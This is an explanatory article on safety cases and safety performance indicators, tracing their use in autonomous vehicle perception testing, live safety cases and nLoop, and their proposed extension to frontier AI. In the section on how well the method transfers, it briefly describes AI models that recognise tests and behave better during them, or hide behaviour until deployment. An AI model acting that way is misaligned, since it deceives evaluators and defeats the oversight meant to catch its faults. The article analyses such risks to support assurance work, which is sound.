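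The railway experiment also exposed a weakness in measuring coverage. The test images included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a score of 99.7%. But there was no label for fog, so the lack of foggy images did not lower the score. Adding artificial fog reduced the overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct ones from 58% to 44%. Coverage also ignores quantity. A single image is enough to count a combination as covered, so the shuttle's 200 night-time pedestrians would be more than sufficient.

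The detector did worst on synthetic images designed to trigger unusual patterns of activity inside the network, missing 98% of signs, but such images may not resemble anything on a real road. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that engineers must check whether artificially created defects could occur within the ODD, and that the value of synthetic test data needs more research. Engineers would also need a separate, representative sample to estimate how often the component will fail in ordinary traffic, because a test set filled with difficult cases cannot show this.

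Sahu and Cârlan recommend a runtime monitor, software that rejects unfamiliar inputs during operation, for situations the tests do not cover. In snow, the miss rate fell to 7.9% among the images the monitor accepted, but they do not report how many it rejected. That number matters as much as the miss rate, because a vehicle that rejects most of its camera images in snow has to stop or rely on other sensors.

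### Decisions left to engineers

Gauerhof and her co-authors call for a "sufficient range" of weather, pedestrians or distances in several of their data requirements. Software can count the night images in a dataset, but someone has to decide how many are sufficient and defend the choice. Paterson and colleagues list this among the open questions for AMLAS, along with how to define precise measures for safety requirements. Calculations like the one for the shuttle can help with the decision, but they depend on an estimate of how many people will be out after dark and a judgement that a 3% miss rate is acceptable.

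Engineers also have to notice what their categories leave out. Fog was missing from the railway labels, so no automated search of those labels would have found it. Paterson and colleagues describe a similar problem with an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would have missed. Its developers had to revise their hazard analysis after deployment to account for this.

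## Monitoring safety claims in operation, from vehicles to frontier AI

A test set or a design model describes a system before it goes into service. If dirt on the lens later cuts the campus shuttle's detection range from 12 metres to 7, the test report and the design model stay the same, and only data from the vehicle can reveal the problem. Several of Cârlan's papers from 2022 onwards are about feeding such data back into the safety case.

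Wagner and Cârlan call the result a live safety case. Software can check its claims against the available evidence, the case always draws on the latest evidence, and a change to the system automatically triggers a search for the affected parts of the case. Cârlan's earlier consistency checks provide that search. The live safety case adds a stream of current data and a set of safety performance indicators (SPIs).

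### Safety performance indicators

An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false. Evidence often consists of measurements and thresholds too, but engineers generally collect it before an assessment, to support a claim. They use SPIs to look for signs that the claim is wrong, and they keep looking after the vehicle enters service.

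The track test is the evidence for the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough to stop. An SPI could be the share of pedestrians whom the shuttle first detects at less than 10 metres, with a threshold of 2%. The share will never be zero, because people step out from behind parked cars. But if the lens is dirty, the shuttle first detects almost everyone at 7 metres or less, and the SPI crosses its threshold within a morning. The university stops the shuttle and cleans the lens. It also has to revise the safety case, perhaps by adding a claim about daily inspections, because the case assumed that the lens would stay clean.

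Wagner and Cârlan say that a larger operator's response may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and update the system or the argument.

They divide SPIs into lagging and leading. Lagging SPIs measure the remaining risk directly, by counting deaths, non-fatal crashes, traffic violations and near misses, and belong to claims near the top of the safety case. Leading SPIs measure things that may go wrong earlier, such as sensor faults or failures of perception, and belong to claims further down. Engineers can start measuring leading SPIs in simulation and road tests, before the vehicle carries passengers.

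Fault trees connect the two types. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures and conditions can lead to a hazard, and engineers give each one an expected rate. If a failure is more common on the road than it was in testing, the company has to investigate, even if nobody has crashed. Engineers also have to compare a leading SPI's predictions with what happens later to check that it predicts harm.

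The shuttle's SPI covers only pedestrians whom the shuttle eventually detects, because someone it never detects leaves no record. To find these missed pedestrians, the university would need a second source of data, such as another sensor or a person who reviews samples of the video.

### Why early crash data are weak evidence

Suppose that harmful events happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of no events in n kilometres is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

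e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the shuttle drives 25,000 km in its first year and injures nobody, the upper bound on its injury rate is 3 per 25,000 km, so that record is compatible with a true rate of three injuries a year.

Claims about rarer events take far more driving to support. To show that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million km, a fleet would have to cover 300 million km without one. That would take 500 vehicles ten years if each drove 60,000 km a year. The developer would probably retrain the software several times in that period, and kilometres driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

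Leading SPIs become informative much sooner. If the shuttle meets 300 pedestrians a day, a week of data is enough to estimate a 2% rate of late detections to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Wagner and Cârlan acknowledge that confidence in the SPIs is low when vehicles first enter service, even if every SPI is within its threshold. Their Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework therefore uses Positive Trust Balance, an approach Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2020. It allows a company to base its first deployment on testing, rigorous engineering, a sound safety culture and a commitment to monitor the vehicles, without first proving that it has met a risk target.

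The framework's argument has three branches. "Live It Right" covers the organisation's safety management and culture, and "Engineer It Right" covers the design and testing of the vehicle. In "Operate It Right", the company argues that failures occur about as often as its fault trees predict and that its operational controls are in place. One such control might be to keep vehicles away from school zones.

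A company could use the promise of monitoring to justify releasing an immature product. The framework guards against this by ruling out low initial goals that rely on later updates to fix the faults. But each company adapts the framework to its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the protection depends on how strict those criteria are.

Wagner and Cârlan also expect that developers will need time to reach the rigour that live safety cases require. Defining SPIs is slow, and the people who approve the safety case must approve the SPIs too. When an SPI crosses its threshold, companies must decide how to weigh safety against keeping vehicles in service. False alarms make this harder. If a safety case has 300 SPIs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, engineers will get about three a week.

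### nLoop and safety cases that change at run time

*Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) describes a commercial version of this idea from Edge Case Research. nLoop connects a safety case to the systems where a company already keeps its safety data, such as databases, issue trackers and testing tools. When new data arrive, the software recalculates the SPIs, then updates the status of the claims and of the whole safety case. If a claim fails, developers or operators change the system, which usually produces new evidence that is fed back into the SPIs.

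This design could lead to overconfidence. A claim's SPIs may all be within their thresholds because the claim has strong support, or only because the vehicles haven't driven far enough for anything to go wrong. A dashboard that showed the claim as valid in both cases would hide the difference. The paper presents a new product, so it is better evidence of nLoop's intended design than of its performance.

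Some systems change too quickly for people to revise the safety case each time. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) consider groups of robots and vehicles that reorganise themselves during operation. For instance, a robot that loses its distance sensor might start using another robot's. There are too many possible combinations for engineers to assess in advance.

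The authors therefore divide the safety case into modules that match the system's services. A service that maps obstacles might combine a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a program that draws the map. Engineers write and support the argument for each basic service beforehand. Before the system uses a new combination of services, software assembles the matching modules into a new safety case and evaluates it, so that the system can choose only combinations with adequate support. The authors extended FASTEN, the tool behind Cârlan's consistency checks, for this purpose and illustrated the method with two factory robots.

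The method assumes that reorganising the services leaves the argument for each basic service valid. That is reasonable if a sensor works the same way whichever robot uses its data, but less so if the services interfere with each other, for example by competing for the same wireless connection.

### The proposal for frontier AI

Cârlan and six co-authors released *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* in December 2024. The account here is second-hand, taken from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 112 studies. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led the review.

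Lee and colleagues describe the central idea as a Dynamic Safety Case Management System, a partly automated process for revising a safety case over time. It uses SPIs and the checkable arguments from Cârlan's earlier research to link claims to the current state of the AI system, because evidence goes out of date as a model's behaviour and uses change. Cârlan and her co-authors demonstrated the process on a safety case template about cyber risk.

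Safety performance indicators (SPIs) and dynamic safety cases both predate the proposal to use them for frontier AI. SPIs are central to the US Federal Aviation Administration's approach to safety assurance, as Wagner and Cârlan note, and UL 4600 uses them for autonomous vehicles. Dynamic safety cases go back at least to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli, who wanted to re-evaluate design assumptions while a system was running.

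Two months before the proposal, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which gave general reasons for using safety cases in this field. They argue that writing out the full argument exposes gaps in a developer's reasoning. They add that safety cases let developers choose their own safety methods, which is useful when a regulator cannot yet write good rules. They recognise that new capabilities and risks may emerge after release, and that an explicit argument makes it easier to see what follows if a safeguard fails.

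Their sketch of a safety case includes a simple rule for updating. Because users find better ways to prompt a model and connect it to other software, the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Someone therefore has to keep measuring how much of the margin is left. Cârlan's proposal is about such continuing work, while Buhl and her co-authors concentrate on why developers should write safety cases and what to include in them.

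### How well the method transfers

The following assessment is independent analysis and does not come from the proposal.

Frontier AI differs from vehicles most in its lack of lagging data. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a model's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is at least one in ten million per year. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the risk is lower. A single year without one gives an upper bound of three events a year, which is too high to be useful. Even a hundred similar models running for ten years would leave the bound 30,000 times too high.

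This also weakens the leading SPIs. A vehicle company can check whether late detections predict crashes, because crashes and near misses happen, but an AI developer cannot check in the same way whether a test score predicts catastrophes. The developer could compare the score with smaller incidents, such as minor cyberattacks that used its model, but would then have to assume that large attacks follow the same pattern.

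A shuttle also has a defined route, speed and range of weather. In contrast, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that work on frontier AI safety cases tends to consider a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting. That makes it hard to decide what to monitor. A chatbot that answers questions and an agent that can run code on a company's servers may use the same model, but they need different SPIs.

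Another problem is that an AI model, unlike a camera, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Habli and his co-authors mention early safety case templates for models that hide their behaviour until deployment. Running the test more often will not help with such models, so the developer would also need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

The available responses also differ. An operator can take its vehicles out of service, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can keep their copies, so the developer may be unable to remove a danger that an SPI reveals.

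Even a developer with full control may act too late. In a worked example about cyberattacks, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists two relevant doubts: new kinds of attack have gone undetected for weeks, and staff under pressure to keep a system online may ignore a shutdown procedure.

Still, the alternative is often a fixed report, which has most of the same weaknesses and does not improve with time. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give attackers significant help. It sets a limit of 20% on a test of 200 hacking tasks, and the model solves 12%. Three months after release, someone publishes software that lets the model work on a problem for longer, and the score rises to 26%. A report written at release would still contain the old score. With an SPI, the developer has already committed to the limit, and passing it gives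 the developer a reason to doubt the claim. It can restrict access while it prepares a different argument, for instance that its safeguards prevent misuse.

Such checks are fairly practical because of how companies release models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers freeze a model before release and then update it in separate steps. Developers can therefore repeat their tests at each update. They would also need to test between updates, since new tools can make even an unchanged model more capable.

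SPIs are unlikely to establish high confidence in a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a small fragment of an argument, with seven independent parts that all had to hold, would require about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach such levels, especially for judgements about the future. The proposal therefore looks most useful for detecting when a claim about a hosted model has stopped being true, and much less useful for proving that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable.

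### Reception and current practice

Lee and colleagues also cite the proposal as a basis for linking their own safety case templates to live measurements. In their template for systems that keep changing, the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The developer supports this claim by comparing the new version with the old one and showing that the SPIs stay within limits set in advance.

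They did not test this template in their case study, which concerns an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. On 200 artificial bids, an AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for two human reviewers. The study compares reviewers at one point in time, so the result is not evidence of whether a developer can keep a safety case up to date.

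Lee and colleagues also caution that live data could overwhelm the people responsible for dynamic safety cases, that revising arguments automatically is computationally complex, and that the field lacks common standards and tools. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed connect safety claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do next.

Other criticism concerns frontier AI safety cases in general. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the method. In their view, most of this work tries to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. In aviation, by contrast, they say an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

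Feakins and colleagues do not discuss Cârlan's proposal. Continuous updating would address part of their criticism, since they want safety cases to cover a system's whole life. But a developer could monitor a model carefully after release and still have no argument about how it chose the training data or whether it should have built the model. Feakins and colleagues would include such decisions in the safety case from the start.

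They also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The worry is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it. SPIs may reduce this problem, because their purpose is to find false claims. They will not help if the developer chooses lenient thresholds or raises them whenever a model comes close to reaching them.

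*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that experts disagree about whether safety cases will do much for frontier AI safety. They largely agree that better methods, basic science and solutions to technical safety problems are missing. Habli and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, even in older industries.

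Companies have taken up the general idea to some extent. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and OpenAI described them in September 2026 as something to aspire to. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests that developers could work on an evolving safety case throughout development. If someone posted a way around a model's safeguards on social media, the response team could consult the safety case to decide whether the remaining safeguards were sufficient. These are suggestions about good practice. It is unclear whether, as of late 2026, any law or company policy required developers to update a safety case after release.
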